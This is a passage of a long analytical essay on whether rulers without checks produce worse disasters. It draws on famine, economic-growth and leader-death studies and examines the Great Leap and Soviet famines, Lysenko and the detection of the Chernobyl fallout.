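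Modern official definitions of famine are based on intensity. The United Nations declares a famine in an area only if, among other conditions, at least two people in every 10,000 are dying of hunger each day. Over a year, that rate would kill 73 people per thousand. Even Anhui's death rate in 1960 was slightly lower, at 69 per thousand averaged over the whole province, though the rate in parts of the province was probably far higher. The UN threshold is designed for deciding where to send aid this month, so it is a poor way to judge Sen's claim about whole countries.

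The word "democratic" is just as flexible. Hueberli's count contains only one famine in a democracy, Nigeria's, so it must either treat Malawi, Niger and Sudan as autocracies at the time of their famines or leave those famines out. Brookings' *Democratic governance is critical to averting famines in Africa* responds to cases like Malawi and Niger by saying that most African countries are still consolidating their democracies. That may be true, but if having a famine is enough to show that a democracy wasn't functioning, no famine could refute Sen's claim. It is fairer to classify governments by their elections and institutions before looking at which ones had famines, as Plümper and Neumayer did.

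### People whose votes count for little

Sudan held competitive elections in 1986 and had a free press, but civil war kept most southern constituencies from voting. Famine struck the south two years later. In northeastern Nigeria in 2016, the Islamist group Boko Haram destroyed food supplies and blocked aid. The army controlled journalists' access to the area, and the Kanuri and Fulani minorities who lived there had little say in national politics. Hueberli blames the slow response for thousands of deaths.

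Sen limits his claim to independent countries, which excludes the famines in Ireland in the 1840s and in India before 1947. In both cases the government answered to a parliament in London that the victims had little or no influence over. The residents of Owens Valley and the Vietnamese under American bombing were in a similar position. Elections protect people whose votes the government needs, so a democracy may neglect a minority much as an autocracy neglects most of its population.

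### War and wealth

Seventeen of Hueberli's 22 famines happened during armed conflicts. Worldwide, the World Peace Foundation's *Natural Disasters and Man-made Famines* attributes 36 famines since 1870 to war, 16 to natural causes, 11 to government policy and 5 to genocide. Wars are also more common under autocrats. According to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Autocracy Instability in Africa* (2023), 9 of Africa's 16 autocracies were in armed conflict, but none of its democracies were.

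War may both destroy democracy and cause famine, in which case peace, rather than democracy, explains why democracies avoid famine. Or elected governments may be better at avoiding civil war, which would make peace one of the ways democracy prevents famine. The five African famines outside wartime all happened under autocracies, as Sen would predict, but five cases are too few to settle the matter.

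Poverty is another possible explanation, since most countries that suffered famines had less than half the income per person that Britain had at the start of its industrial revolution. In Plümper and Neumayer's model, an extra $100 of income per person goes with about 46 per cent fewer deaths, nearly as large an effect as one point of political rights. Each step up a four-level scale of civil conflict goes with almost five times as many deaths. The effect of political rights remains after the model accounts for income and conflict, but there have been too few large famines for any statistical model to separate these causes reliably.

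Sen's best answer to the poverty objection is that some very poor democracies have coped with severe shortages. Between 1979 and 1984, food production fell by 38 per cent in Zimbabwe and 17 per cent in Botswana, and neither had a famine. It fell by only 11 or 12 per cent in Sudan and Ethiopia, and both had famines. This is good evidence that famines can be prevented, but weaker evidence that elections prevent them, because Sudan and Ethiopia were also fighting civil wars.

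### Autocracies that prevented famine

Sen claims that democracy is enough to prevent famine, but he doesn't claim that it is necessary. *Famine Prevention in Africa* describes successful relief in Kenya, Zimbabwe, Cape Verde and Botswana, and credits direct public support for people in need rather than economic growth or larger harvests. Kenya was a one-party state when it averted a famine in 1984. China's government took less grain from flooded provinces in 1954 and 1956, a few years before the Great Leap famine.

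These cases show that an unchecked ruler can prevent a famine when he knows about it and wants to, but not that he will do so the next time. The people of Hubei had no more power over Beijing in 1954, when it sent them grain, than in 1959.

### The hunger that newspapers ignore

Sen calls famine "the easiest case" for showing what democracy can do, and ordinary poverty is a harder one. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Drèze and Sen compared normal death rates in the 1980s, which were 12 per thousand in India and 7 per thousand in China. For India's 781 million people, the difference came to about 3.9 million deaths a year. So roughly every eight years, India lost more people to its higher normal death rate than China had lost in the famine.

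The comparison assumes that India could have matched China's death rate. It shows that four decades of elections and a free press had not prevented the extra deaths, but not that either caused them. It also makes unchecked rule harder to judge, because the party that caused the famine also ran the public health campaigns that helped lower China's death rate.

Myhrvold-Hanssen plausibly explains the difference between famine and chronic hunger. Hunger that is as bad this year as last year isn't news in the way a sudden famine is. In the early 2000s more than half of India's children under five were malnourished, yet newspapers paid this less attention than a single acute crisis. Relieving chronic poverty also takes much more government effort than providing a few months of food and public works, so Sen's premise that the problem is easy to solve doesn't hold there.

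Some Indian states did far better than others under the same national constitution. In 1981 women in the poor southern state of Kerala had a life expectancy of 67.6 years, compared with 52.1 in India as a whole. Their literacy rate was 71 per cent, compared with 26 per cent nationally. Myhrvold-Hanssen credits land reform and education rather than greater political freedom. He suggests that literacy also made the press more useful, because journalists have more reason to report on people who will read what they write.

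## Do unchecked rulers do worse on average?

Unchecked rulers presided over many of the worst policy disasters of the twentieth century, but they were also very common. Only 31.5 per cent of countries were democracies in 1960, by the count of Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019), in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*. A list of disasters under dictators therefore can't show that dictatorship causes disasters. Suppose a century had 100 regimes, with these outcomes:

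| | Disaster | No disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Checked | 2 | 18 | 20 |

Eight of the ten disasters happened under unchecked rulers, but the risk was one in ten for both kinds of regime, because 80 regimes were unchecked and only 20 were checked. If there had been 40 checked regimes, still with two disasters, the risk under unchecked rulers would have been twice as high as under checked ones. A historian who studied only the ten disasters couldn't tell which was the case.

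Social scientists call this selection on the outcome, which means choosing cases by how they turned out. Admirers of strong rulers do it too when they list Singapore and South Korea and leave out Mobutu's Zaire. Detailed histories can show how a disaster happened, but to learn how much more likely one system made it, researchers also have to count the regimes that avoided such disasters, as they did for famines. Economic growth is only a rough guide to how well people live, but most countries have decades of figures for it.

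### Does democracy raise incomes?

Acemoglu and colleagues followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010 and counted 122 transitions to democracy and 71 reversals. The main difficulty in measuring democracy's effect on growth is that dictators tend to fall in bad times, so income per person usually dips just before a transition. If the economy then recovers, anyone who compares growth rates before and after will credit democracy with a recovery that might have happened anyway.

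To deal with this, they compared countries whose incomes had followed similar paths in recent years, and allowed for lasting differences between countries. They estimate that 25 years after becoming a democracy, a country has about 20 per cent more income per person than it would have had otherwise, or roughly 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year.

Acemoglu and colleagues also used regional waves of democratisation. A country is more likely to democratise when similar neighbours do, and the neighbours' politics should have little to do with its own economic prospects. This method gave an estimate of about 25 per cent. The assumption is debatable because neighbours also trade with each other and face the same economic shocks, though they tried to allow for those.

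Later work mostly supports a positive effect but leaves its timing and size less certain. *The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (2026) repeated the analysis for 148 countries with longer records and found a very similar immediate effect, though it was less statistically significant in one version. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* (2025) finds that part of the early gain overlaps with changes in countries' foreign alignments, and that a separate link with democracy emerges more gradually. For Benin, *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) estimates that staying autocratic after 1990 would have cost each person, on average, about 4 to 5 per cent of 2015 income per head each year.

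Unchecked rulers probably do somewhat worse on average. But democracy in these studies combines elections, limits on leaders and wider participation, so the results don't show how much the limits alone contribute. A loss of 0.7 percentage points of growth a year is also far less severe than the Great Leap famine, but an average can obscure a few ruinous governments among many ordinary ones.

### What happens when a leader dies?

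In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) tested how much economic growth depends on a country's leader. Leaders often lose office because the economy is doing badly, so Jones and Olken looked at 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths should be unrelated to the economy. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

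Growth is erratic, so it would change somewhat even if leaders made no difference. The test is whether it changes more than usual. Let J be the variance of the changes after these deaths, divided by the variance expected from ordinary fluctuations. If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, then the effect of having a leader one standard deviation better (better than about five in six) is

θ = σ √((J − 1) / T)

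Here σ is the normal variation in annual growth, about 6 percentage points, and T is the five-year window. J was 1.312, which gives an effect of about 1.5 percentage points a year. For autocrats alone, J was 1.621, which gives 2.1 points. Deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effects were strongest for those who ruled without a legislature or political party.

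The average change in growth after a leader's death was almost exactly zero. Some countries did much better under the next leader and others did much worse. We would expect this if unchecked power mainly widens the range of results, because a country's results then depend more on who happens to hold power.

Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, dispute the contrast between regimes, finding that few leaders had a measurable effect on growth and that leaders in non-democracies were no more likely to have one than leaders in democracies. They also warn that average growth during a leader's time in office is almost useless for measuring the leader's contribution. Growth in China rose from 1.7 per cent a year under Mao to 5.9 per cent afterwards, but on this view we can't tell from those numbers alone how much of the difference was due to Mao.

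Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used growth figures from 1876 to 2010 to test whether leaders matter. They shuffled the order of each country's leaders a thousand times, keeping each leader's term whole. If leaders do matter, the real order should match the ups and downs of growth better than the shuffled ones do. Overall, only three shuffles in a thousand matched growth better than the real order.

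In countries that were always autocracies, about 5 per cent of the shuffles showed a larger leader effect than the real order, which is suggestive but not conclusive. In permanent democracies about half did, so there was no sign of leader effects. The effect was also clear in countries that switched between the two systems. Berry and Fowler point out that democratic leaders may still matter, but that voters and parties may choose people of similar quality, which would also narrow the range of outcomes.

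### The best and worst autocracies

Besley and Kudamatsu (2007), in *Making Autocracy Work*, compared growth under 313 regimes that lasted at least five years. Autocracies made up 35 of the regimes in the top fifth, more than half. Like a list of disasters, that count partly reflects how many autocracies there were. The full distributions are more informative. They show that autocracies were more likely than democracies to do very well and also more likely to do very badly. Knutsen (2018), in *Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, likewise finds a wider spread of growth among autocracies, using data on more than 180 political units going back to 1789.

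Many autocrats aren't unchecked, however, because a group of insiders can remove them. Besley and Kudamatsu call this group the selectorate and argue that it can hold the leader to account, somewhat as an electorate does, provided its members expect to stay in power after the leader goes. In China after 1976, the Politburo gradually moved power from Hua Guofeng, who wanted to continue Mao's policies, to Deng Xiaoping. In Romania, the economy grew quickly while senior communists still chose the leader. By the time central planning ran into trouble in the late 1970s, Nicolae Ceaușescu had freed himself from their control, and nobody could stop his ruinous policies of the 1980s.

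Leaders changed in 13 per cent of years in the economically successful autocracies, 7 per cent in the other autocracies and 26 per cent in democracies. The higher turnover in the successful autocracies fits the theory, although it could also reflect other differences between the regimes. Franco's Spain doesn't fit, because no group could readily remove Franco, yet in 1957 he appointed reforming ministers and then accepted their plan even though it went against his own ideology.

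More recent evidence also suggests that the least constrained autocracies do worst. In *The Personalist Penalty*, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025) tried eight sets of income figures, eight definitions of autocracy and six measures of personalism, meaning how far power rests with one person. Whenever autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the shortfall was concentrated in personalist regimes. Dictatorships with stronger institutions grew about as fast as democracies. The Becker Friedman Institute notes in its summary of this working paper that the penalty appears under some measures of personalism but not others.

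### Why the spread matters

Two systems can have the same average and very different numbers of catastrophes. Suppose growth under both checked and unchecked rulers follows a bell curve centred on 2 per cent a year, but the curve is twice as wide for unchecked rulers. Suppose also that a regime counts as a catastrophe if its economy shrinks by more than 4 per cent a year.

| | Checked | Unchecked |
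|---|---|---|
| Average growth | 2% | 2% |
| Standard deviation | 2 points | 4 points |
| Triumphs per 1,000 regimes (growth above 8%) | 1 | 67 |
| Catastrophes per 1,000 regimes (growth below −4%) | 1 | 67 |

Doubling the spread of growth outcomes produces about fifty times as many catastrophes. It also produces an equal number of extra triumphs, so someone who cared only about average growth would have no reason to prefer either system.

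That changes if a country cannot recover from a catastrophe. Suppose a checked government produces 100 units of welfare in every generation. An unchecked one has a 5 per cent chance in each generation of producing nothing, and otherwise produces about 105, so it also averages 100. If every generation can start afresh, both systems average 2,000 units over twenty generations. But if the first collapse is permanent, it also takes away the welfare of every later generation. The unchecked system then averages only about 1,280 units, and has a 64 per cent chance of collapsing within the twenty generations.

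China's death rate had returned to its trend by 1962, and a ruined country may get help from abroad. A world with a single ruler would have no neighbours to help it, so a given chance of disaster would be more serious. By the same reasoning, though, a single ruler would be preferable if a divided world had a higher risk of a war that nobody could recover from.

### What concentrated power can do

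The most common argument for concentrated power is that it can act quickly. The columnist Thomas Friedman, whom Acemoglu and colleagues quote, wrote in 2009 that China's single party "can just impose the politically difficult but critically important policies" a society needs. He made this conditional on the rulers being reasonably enlightened, but an unchecked system cannot enforce that condition.

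A secure ruler may also plan further ahead than a politician who faces an election in two years. Suppose a canal costs 30 million yuan and raises farm incomes by 20 million a year. The ruler takes a quarter of that in tax, so he recovers his money after six years. A ruler who expects to be gone in three years won't build it, but one who expects to stay for twenty will, even if he cares only about his own revenue. Economists call such a ruler a stationary bandit, because he robs the same people every year and so gains when they prosper.

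The evidence for this is mixed. Jones and Olken found that neither a leader's age nor his time in office predicted how growth would change after his death, and Besley and Kudamatsu found that successful autocracies replaced their leaders more often than other autocracies did. The ruling group, rather than the leader, may need the long horizon. If insiders expect to keep power whoever leads them, they can dismiss a bad leader without fear of losing it.

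The people who can remove an autocrat, called the selectorate, may give him more reason to govern well than voters give an elected leader. In Besley and Kudamatsu's model, if voters are split into two hostile groups, each mainly concerned with its own share, the rival group will vote against a leader however well he governs, so he gains less by governing well. Such a democracy generally does worse in the model than an autocracy with a strong selectorate, but better than an autocracy whose leader nobody can remove. A democracy whose voters reward good policy usually does best.

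Some authoritarian governments have greatly improved public health. Besley and Kudamatsu compared life expectancy with what each country's income would predict, and communist regimes in China, Cuba and Vietnam were among the best performers. China did better by this standard under Mao than after him. Concentrated power can make a health campaign easier to carry out, but it doesn't ensure that a ruler will want one. On average, people in democracies lived longer than people in autocracies with the same income. Besley and Kudamatsu also cite a study of sub-Saharan Africa in the 1990s, which found that babies born to the same mother were more likely to survive after their country democratised.

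### What checks can cost

Checks can block a correction as well as a mistake. From 1652, a single deputy in the parliament of Poland–Lithuania could end a session and cancel everything it had passed. Nobles valued this rule, the liberum veto, as a protection against royal tyranny. By the eighteenth century the country needed more taxes and a larger army, because its neighbours had become much stronger. But under Augustus III (1733–1763), only one parliament passed any laws, and repeated plans to enlarge the army failed. Foreign powers bribed deputies to obstruct sessions.

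Reformers had attacked the veto for decades before parliament abolished it in 1791. By 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country among themselves, and Poland did not regain its independence until 1918. The veto was only one cause, since Russia invaded in 1792 partly to undo the reforms and might have done the same if they had come earlier. Few constitutions have given every legislator such a veto, so Poland is an extreme case, as Mao's China is among autocracies.

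## Did these rulers lack information, or did they want something else?

More accurate reports could have saved lives in China in 1959 only if the leaders cared whether the villagers ate. Better reports can even do harm if a ruler has other aims.

### Splitting the loss

Let W(a) be the welfare of the people affected when the ruler takes action a, and compare four actions:

- a₁ is the best action for the people affected.
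- a₂ is the best action for the ruler's own aims if he knows the facts.
- a₃ is the best action for the ruler's aims given the reports he has received.
- a₄ is what he actually does.

The total loss, W(a₁) − W(a₄), is the sum of three parts:

objective loss = W(a₁) − W(a₂)

information loss = W(a₂) − W(a₃)

commitment loss = W(a₃) − W(a₄)

"The facts" should mean what someone in the system already knew. Otherwise a drought nobody could have foreseen would count as the ruler's failure.

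Suppose a governor cares most about steel, but also wants healthy farmers because they feed the steelworkers. On a scale where the best policy for the people scores 100, the policy he would choose with full knowledge scores 90. His officials exaggerate the harvest, so the best policy he could choose from their reports scores 50. But he has already publicly announced a harsher policy, which scores 30, and he keeps to it even though the reports no longer support it.

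A second governor wants to empty a rebellious valley by taking all its food. If he knew the facts, he would succeed, and welfare would be 0. But the villagers have hidden part of the harvest, and local officials tell him the barns are empty. He calls off the search, and welfare is 40.

| | First governor | Second governor |
|---|---|---|
| Best action for the people | 100 | 100 |
| Best for his aims, knowing the facts | 90 | 0 |
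| Best for his aims, given the reports | 50 | 40 |
| Action taken | 30 | 40 |
| Objective loss | 10 | 100 |
| Information loss | 40 | −40 |
| Commitment loss | 20 | 0 |

Full information could raise welfare under the first governor from 30 to 70, or to 90 if it also ended his stubbornness. Under the second governor it would lower welfare from 40 to 0, so his information loss is negative.

Deceiving the government saved lives in China too. Provincial officials secretly sold grain back to hungry villages, and *Key Arguments*, a summary of Dikötter's book posted on his website, describes people hiding, stealing and smuggling to survive. If Beijing had known about this food, it might have left it alone or taken it.

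Nobody can measure these losses for an actual famine, but sometimes one of them is clearly the largest. The planners who let the Aral Sea shrink knew that it would and thought the cotton was worth more, so most of that loss came from their objective.

### Did Mao know?

Fan and colleagues attribute much of the Great Leap famine to false harvest reports, which they think deceived Beijing. *Key Arguments* calls the idea that Beijing was deceived "largely a myth", at most partly true for the autumn of 1958. According to Dikötter, China had bought heavily from abroad in 1958, and Zhou Enlai, with Mao's backing, squeezed the villages to pay the bills. China also shipped free grain to its allies during the famine. If Dikötter is right, the famine resulted mostly from the leaders' goals rather than a lack of information.

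The central party apparatus knew early that some people were starving. *Zhou Xun (ed), The Great Famine in China, 1958-1962* (Bernstein, 2013) reviews a collection of party documents that includes a summary of telephone reports from 25 April 1958. The Central Committee's general office distributed the summary six weeks before the first record harvest claims. The summary reported severe food shortages in 16 provinces and regions, with 150,000 people fleeing their villages in Shandong and 795 deaths in Gansu. Its compilers blamed local officials for not selling grain back to the villages in time.

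Ó Gráda thinks the leaders learned the scale of the famine much later, and finds support in Dikötter's own book. In October 1960 Mao received a report on Xinyang, a prefecture in Henan where hunger and violence had killed about a million people, and it visibly shook him. Liu Shaoqi grasped the extent of the disaster only when he visited his home village. Ó Gráda accuses Mao of "reckless miscalculation and culpable ignorance", which he distinguishes from knowingly starving millions.

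These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a leader can know that people are starving without knowing how many. A ruler who would accept a thousand deaths for steel might not accept twenty million. The documents of 1958 therefore don't show what Mao would have done with an honest count in 1959. His reaction to the Xinyang report is better evidence. He blamed class enemies among the lower officials, but he also ordered investigations, and concessions to the peasants followed. This suggests at least part of the loss came from missing information.

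### "Let half the people die"

The most disputed evidence of Mao's aims comes from a party conference in Shanghai on 25 March 1959, where he interrupted Li Xiannian's report on grain procurement several times. Mao said that peasants would not rebel as long as the state took no more than a third of the grain, and that when food ran short, it was better to "let half the people die" and have the rest eat well.

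The journalist Mark O'Neill, in *A calamity made by man*, takes this remark as irrefutable proof that Mao knew of mass starvation and condoned it. Bernstein reads it as hyperbole, noting that Mao had talked just as casually about losing half the population in a nuclear war. In October 1958 Mao also showed concern about 40,000 people who had starved in Yunnan province, and shortly after the Shanghai meeting he worried about 25.2 million people at risk of starvation. But Bernstein adds that from late summer 1959 Mao essentially forgot about the problem until the Xinyang report.

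Other critics of Dikötter think Mao was talking about factories, not people. On their reading, China was building too many factories at once, and Mao wanted to "starve" half of the projects so the rest could get enough materials. The Indian research group RUPE (2014) also cites the historian Warren Sun's charge that Dikötter distorted documents. Just before the disputed sentence, Mao said distributing resources evenly would ruin the Great Leap, which fits factories at least as well as food. But he was interrupting a report on grain, and he had just been discussing how much of it the state could take.

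The remark about a third of the grain may also show how large a harvest Mao expected. In November 1958 Tan Zhenlin had guaranteed him a harvest of at least 375 million tons. A third of that would be 125 million tons, almost twice what the state collected even in 1959. If Mao meant a third as a practical limit, then by March he was probably thinking of a much smaller harvest. That supports Dikötter's view that the leaders had stopped believing the wildest claims, although it doesn't show that they knew the true figure.

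Mao's words may have led to deaths, whatever he meant by them. Soon afterwards a poster appeared in Shandong claiming that he had ordered half the population to starve. Bernstein thinks such talk may have encouraged officials to collect grain even where it meant condemning people to death. Officials took 39.7 per cent of the next harvest, a figure that does not subtract any grain resold to the villages.

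### Stalin and the Ukrainians

The Soviet famine of 1932–33 is a better test of a ruler's aims, because researchers can compare how the state treated different peoples. Stalin's government had forced peasants into collective farms and was taking their grain to feed the cities and pay for imported machinery. Estimates of deaths range from 5 to 10.8 million, with about 40 per cent in Ukraine. Between normal years and 1933, the death rate rose from 18 to about 60 per thousand in Ukraine, and from about 22 to 30 in Russia and Belarus.

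Markevich, Naumenko and Qian (2024), in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33*, first asked whether Ukraine had enough food. Official figures exaggerated the harvest, but a secret report for the highest officials gave the share that the state had collected. The state had weighed the grain it collected, so the researchers could calculate the harvest by dividing that weight by the share. In 1932 Ukraine grew 9.1 million tons of grain, down from 16.8 million the year before, and the state took 4.2 million.

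| Grain in Ukraine after the 1932 harvest | Kilograms per person per day |
|---|---|
| What villagers kept | 0.50 |
| Estimated need | 0.78 |
| All of Ukraine's grain, shared equally between town and country | 0.79 |
| What villagers would have had if the state had taken nothing | 1.01 |

The other republics grew enough for about a kilogram per person without any Ukrainian grain. Ukraine's own margin was thin, because these figures count seed for the next sowing as food. But the estimated need is an official allowance for people doing hard work, and people can survive on less.

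Markevich and colleagues then compared death rates in 19 provinces of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. Among provinces that grew the same amount of grain per head and were equally urban, those with a larger share of ethnic Ukrainians had higher death rates. The estimated difference between a province with no Ukrainians and one with only Ukrainians is 51 deaths per thousand. Grain production per head made no clear difference to death rates. Meng and colleagues had thought that Soviet death rates, like Chinese ones, were higher in more productive regions, so this weakens the parallel with their explanation of the Chinese famine.

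Geography alone can't easily explain why death rates were higher where more Ukrainians lived. The same pattern appears among provinces outside Ukraine and among districts within the same province. Death rates dropped sharply at the border from Ukraine into Russia, but the drop disappears after adjusting for how many Ukrainians lived in each district. Other minorities did not die at unusually high rates. In the famine of 1892, under the tsars, areas with more Ukrainians did not have more deaths than others.

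The state also took a larger share of the harvest from Ukrainians, an estimated 18 percentage points more in an entirely Ukrainian province than in one with no Ukrainians. Markevich and colleagues calculate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other groups, famine deaths would have been 92 per cent lower in Ukraine and 77 per cent lower in the three republics together. About half of this effect came from grain collection.

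Those percentages are less certain than the pattern. Nobody recorded deaths by ethnicity, so the researchers inferred them from where people lived. Their model also predicts only about 1.5 million famine deaths in Ukraine, while demographers estimate 2.6 to 3.9 million. When the researchers instead counted survivors by birth year in the 1939 census, the bias accounted for 50 per cent of the missing people in Ukraine and 14 per cent in the three republics.

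Broadstreet's *Stalin's Famine* summarises an earlier study by Naumenko, which found that the weather did not explain the fall in Ukraine's harvest and that districts with more collective farming had more deaths. The historian Mark Tauger argues in *Counter-Reply to Naumenko on the Soviet Famine in Ukraine in 1933* that Naumenko's papers on the famine rely on invalid evidence.

### Did Stalin want people to starve?

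Davies and Wheatcroft (2006), two historians of the Soviet economy, found no evidence in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33* that Stalin wanted to starve the peasants, though they wrote long before the new data on Ukrainians appeared. They point out that the government cut the grain quota for Ukraine's peasant farms from 5.83 to 3.77 million tons and reduced Soviet grain exports from 4.8 to 1.8 million tons. Between February and July 1933 the Politburo made 35 secret decisions to send food to the countryside, mainly to Ukraine and the North Caucasus. In March the Ukrainian party leader wrote to ask Moscow for more grain, which he would probably not have done if Stalin was known to want the peasants dead. Townspeople were hungry too, and in early summer urban death rates were at least double the normal level.

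These are good reasons to doubt that there was a general plan to starve the peasants, but they don't show that Stalin tried hard to save them. Even the lower quota was more than officials could extract from Ukraine's peasant farms, where they collected only 3.53 million tons. The 1.8 million tons exported would have fed about six million people for a year at the estimated need per person. Davies and Wheatcroft themselves conclude that Stalin was "more concerned with the fate of industrialisation than with the lives of the peasants". By the definition used here, that is an objective failure even if he never wanted anyone to starve.

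In *Stalin and the Soviet famine of 1932*, the economist Michael Ellman (2007) goes further, suggesting that starvation was a cheap substitute for mass deportations that the government had cancelled. Davies and Wheatcroft had already answered an earlier version of this argument. They said the government dropped the deportations because the receiving regions could not take in so many people, and that Stalin surely knew the famine was killing ordinary collective farmers as well as supposed class enemies.

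The absence of written orders is weaker evidence if historians cannot see all the papers. Wheatcroft says on the socialist website WSWS (2023) that he and Davies used party archives up to the Central Committee. They could not directly use the Politburo and secret police archives, though colleagues gave them some access to the material.

The plan published in 1928 shows that the bias against Ukrainians began before the famine. Of two provinces with the same production target, the plan would have left an entirely Ukrainian one with 0.275 kilograms less grain per person per day than one with no Ukrainians. But the targets were so high that, if met, everyone would still have had enough to eat. Markevich and colleagues therefore leave open when the regime decided to let Ukrainians die. It may have intended the deaths from the start, or planned only to keep Ukrainians poorer and then refused to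 give up the grain when the harvest failed. According to a summary of an earlier version of their paper, *The political economic causes of the Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33*, the evidence fitted an attempt to control grain production "rather than an intent to exterminate Ukrainians".

Part of the bias could also have been an information failure. Ukrainian peasants had resisted collectivisation more than others, so Moscow may have been quicker to suspect them of hiding grain. Stalin wrote in May 1933 that peasants were waging a "silent war" on the state. But in January Moscow had closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop peasants from fleeing en masse. If it had believed these peasants had plenty of hidden food, it would have had less reason to expect them to flee.

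There is strong evidence that Stalin valued industry above peasants' lives, and fairly good evidence that his government treated Ukrainians worse than others. The evidence that he wanted a famine is weak.

### Ignorance of the ruler's own making

An information loss may result from what the ruler wants. Suppose an independent newspaper would have reduced the first governor's information loss from 40 to 5, but he closed it in January because it threatened his position. In July he believes the false harvest figures. An observer who looks only at July will see an information failure, but 35 of the 40 points come from the governor's January decision to protect his power. An honest report in July might help once, but he would still have a reason to silence whoever wrote the next one.

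China's campaigns against "rightists" had a similar effect. Investigators later found six cases in which local authorities had intercepted letters to Mao or other party leaders. A county secretary in Guizhou province had the police hold back 100 such letters. In one, a propaganda official told Mao about false harvest figures and mass starvation. The official's superiors humiliated him in public and sent him to hard labour. In a Sichuan county, some villagers walked to other counties to post their complaints.

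Mao didn't order anyone to intercept these letters, and he may not have known that it was happening. But he had recognised in 1958 that officials' fear of being labelled rightists was distorting their behaviour, and he launched another campaign against rightists the following summer. The party labelled 3.65 million officials as rightists in 1959–60 and admitted in 1961 that 70 per cent of the cases were wrong. Ó Gráda likewise says that the leaders created the closed system that kept them ignorant.

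False beliefs can also change what a ruler wants. Once Stalin decided that hungry peasants were saboteurs, sending them food could look like rewarding an enemy.

### What evidence can separate them

Davies and Wheatcroft doubt that anyone can divide the deaths by cause. Stalin sometimes agreed to lower a region's quota and sometimes refused. When he refused, he may have thought the towns would starve otherwise, he may have wrongly believed the peasants had hidden grain, or he may have wanted them to starve. For any one refusal, historians usually can't tell. China's grain shipments are ambiguous in the same way. Other kinds of evidence are more useful:

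- Some decisions make sense only if the ruler was mistaken, such as the cut in the area that China sowed with grain.
- Unequal treatment of similar groups points to aims, as with the Ukrainians, unless the ruler also had worse information about one of them.
- A ruler who changes course soon after receiving news he believes was probably missing it before. If he carries on, the cause is more likely to be his aims or his commitment to the policy.
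- Efforts to hide a disaster suggest that the ruler knows about it. Lenin's government openly admitted the famine of 1921–22, and American aid saved many lives. Stalin sought no foreign grain in 1933, partly because doing so would have exposed his claims about collective farming.
- Private letters and secret minutes are the most direct evidence of what a ruler believed and wanted, but *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* reports that the most sensitive Chinese files are still closed.

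A commitment loss is the hardest to identify. Checking whether a successor continues the policy helps only if he has the same aims and receives the same reports, and new rulers usually bring new aims and new advisers.

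## What ended these errors?

The report on mass deaths in Xinyang reached Mao in October 1960, six months after the worst of them. One in eight residents had starved between October 1959 and April 1960. O'Neill writes in *The politics of death* that the local government took residents' food and forcibly stopped them from escaping.

The report hastened the end of the Leap, but the leaders had already begun to retreat. In August they had told the foreign trade ministry to start buying Western grain again. The South China Morning Post reports that Lu Xianwen, who had run Xinyang during the famine, later complained that people had starved in other places that spring too. He had an obvious motive for saying so, but people had in fact starved elsewhere.

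### Grain from abroad

China made "test purchases" of foreign grain in early 1958 because food was short, then stopped them when the Leap began. The historian Chad Mitcham credits a much larger programme, begun in late 1960, to Zhou Enlai, Li Xiannian and the economic planner Chen Yun. According to the CIA's *Communist China's Imports of Grain*, China bought about 17 million tons from the start of 1961 to May 1963, mostly from Canada and Australia. It kept about 15 million tons, one and a half times its net exports from 1958 to 1960.

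The imports came too late for most of the victims, but they probably sped up the recovery, because the state had to take one ton less from the villages for each ton it imported to feed the coastal cities.

The sellers did not need to know about the famine to help relieve it. In 1961 Canada sold China 234 million bushels of grain for $362 million. Its finance department noted that the Chinese wanted the grain as soon as possible but discounted the possibility of famine, according to Blacklock's Reporter's *Gov't Dismissed Epic Famine In 1961 Wheat Sale*. Canadian farmers had a surplus to sell partly because Mao had no say in how they farmed.

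From 11 January to 7 February 1962, more than 7,000 officials met in Beijing to review what had gone wrong. Liu Shaoqi delivered the main report, *Report at the Expanded Central Work Meeting* (Liu 1962, Wilson Center archive). Deng Xiaoping told the conference that Liu had held the Central Committee primarily responsible for some of the recent errors. Mao criticised himself and took a less active role. The famine was almost over by then, so the conference mainly made it harder to revive the Leap. But Mao kept his position, and during the Cultural Revolution his followers purged Liu, who died in custody in 1969.

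### The fall of Lysenko's protector

Lysenko remained influential after Stalin's death, until Khrushchev fell from power. Khrushchev's colleagues in the party leadership forced him out in October 1964, and within months Lysenko lost his post as head of the Academy of Sciences' genetics institute.

Scientists had already weakened Lysenko. In June 1964 the physicist Andrei Sakharov urged the Soviet Academy of Sciences to reject one of Lysenko's allies as a full member, and it did so by a large majority. Members voted by secret ballot, so they could defy Khrushchev's favourite without being identified.

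The success of genetics abroad also helped the critics. James Watson and Francis Crick had described the structure of DNA in 1953, and American farmers were growing high-yielding hybrid maize that breeders had developed using genetics. Khrushchev admired this maize and imported the seed, but he kept backing Lysenko. The critics had a good argument from foreign results for more than a decade before they could act on it.

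### An alarm in Sweden

On the morning of 28 April 1986 a radiation alarm sounded at Forsmark, a nuclear power station in Sweden, as workers passed through the gate. They had walked across open ground, and the reactor buildings showed nothing abnormal. The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) gives the sequence:

1. At about 10:00 the institute heard about the alarm. Other Swedish sites, Finland and Denmark soon confirmed higher readings.
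2. After 12:15 defence researchers analysed an air filter from Stockholm. The mix of radioactive substances showed that a reactor had caused the fallout.
3. Weather records traced the air back over Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine.
4. By about 13:00 the institute had a list of five possible sites, including Chernobyl.

*Monitoring the fallout*, by Jensen and Lindhe, reports that suspicion first fell on the Ignalina plant in Lithuania because it was much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl was. Swedish defence researchers had built their network of air filters to check that countries were keeping to bans on nuclear tests. Because Sweden had not relied on Soviet assurances about testing, it already had a network that could detect a Soviet accident.

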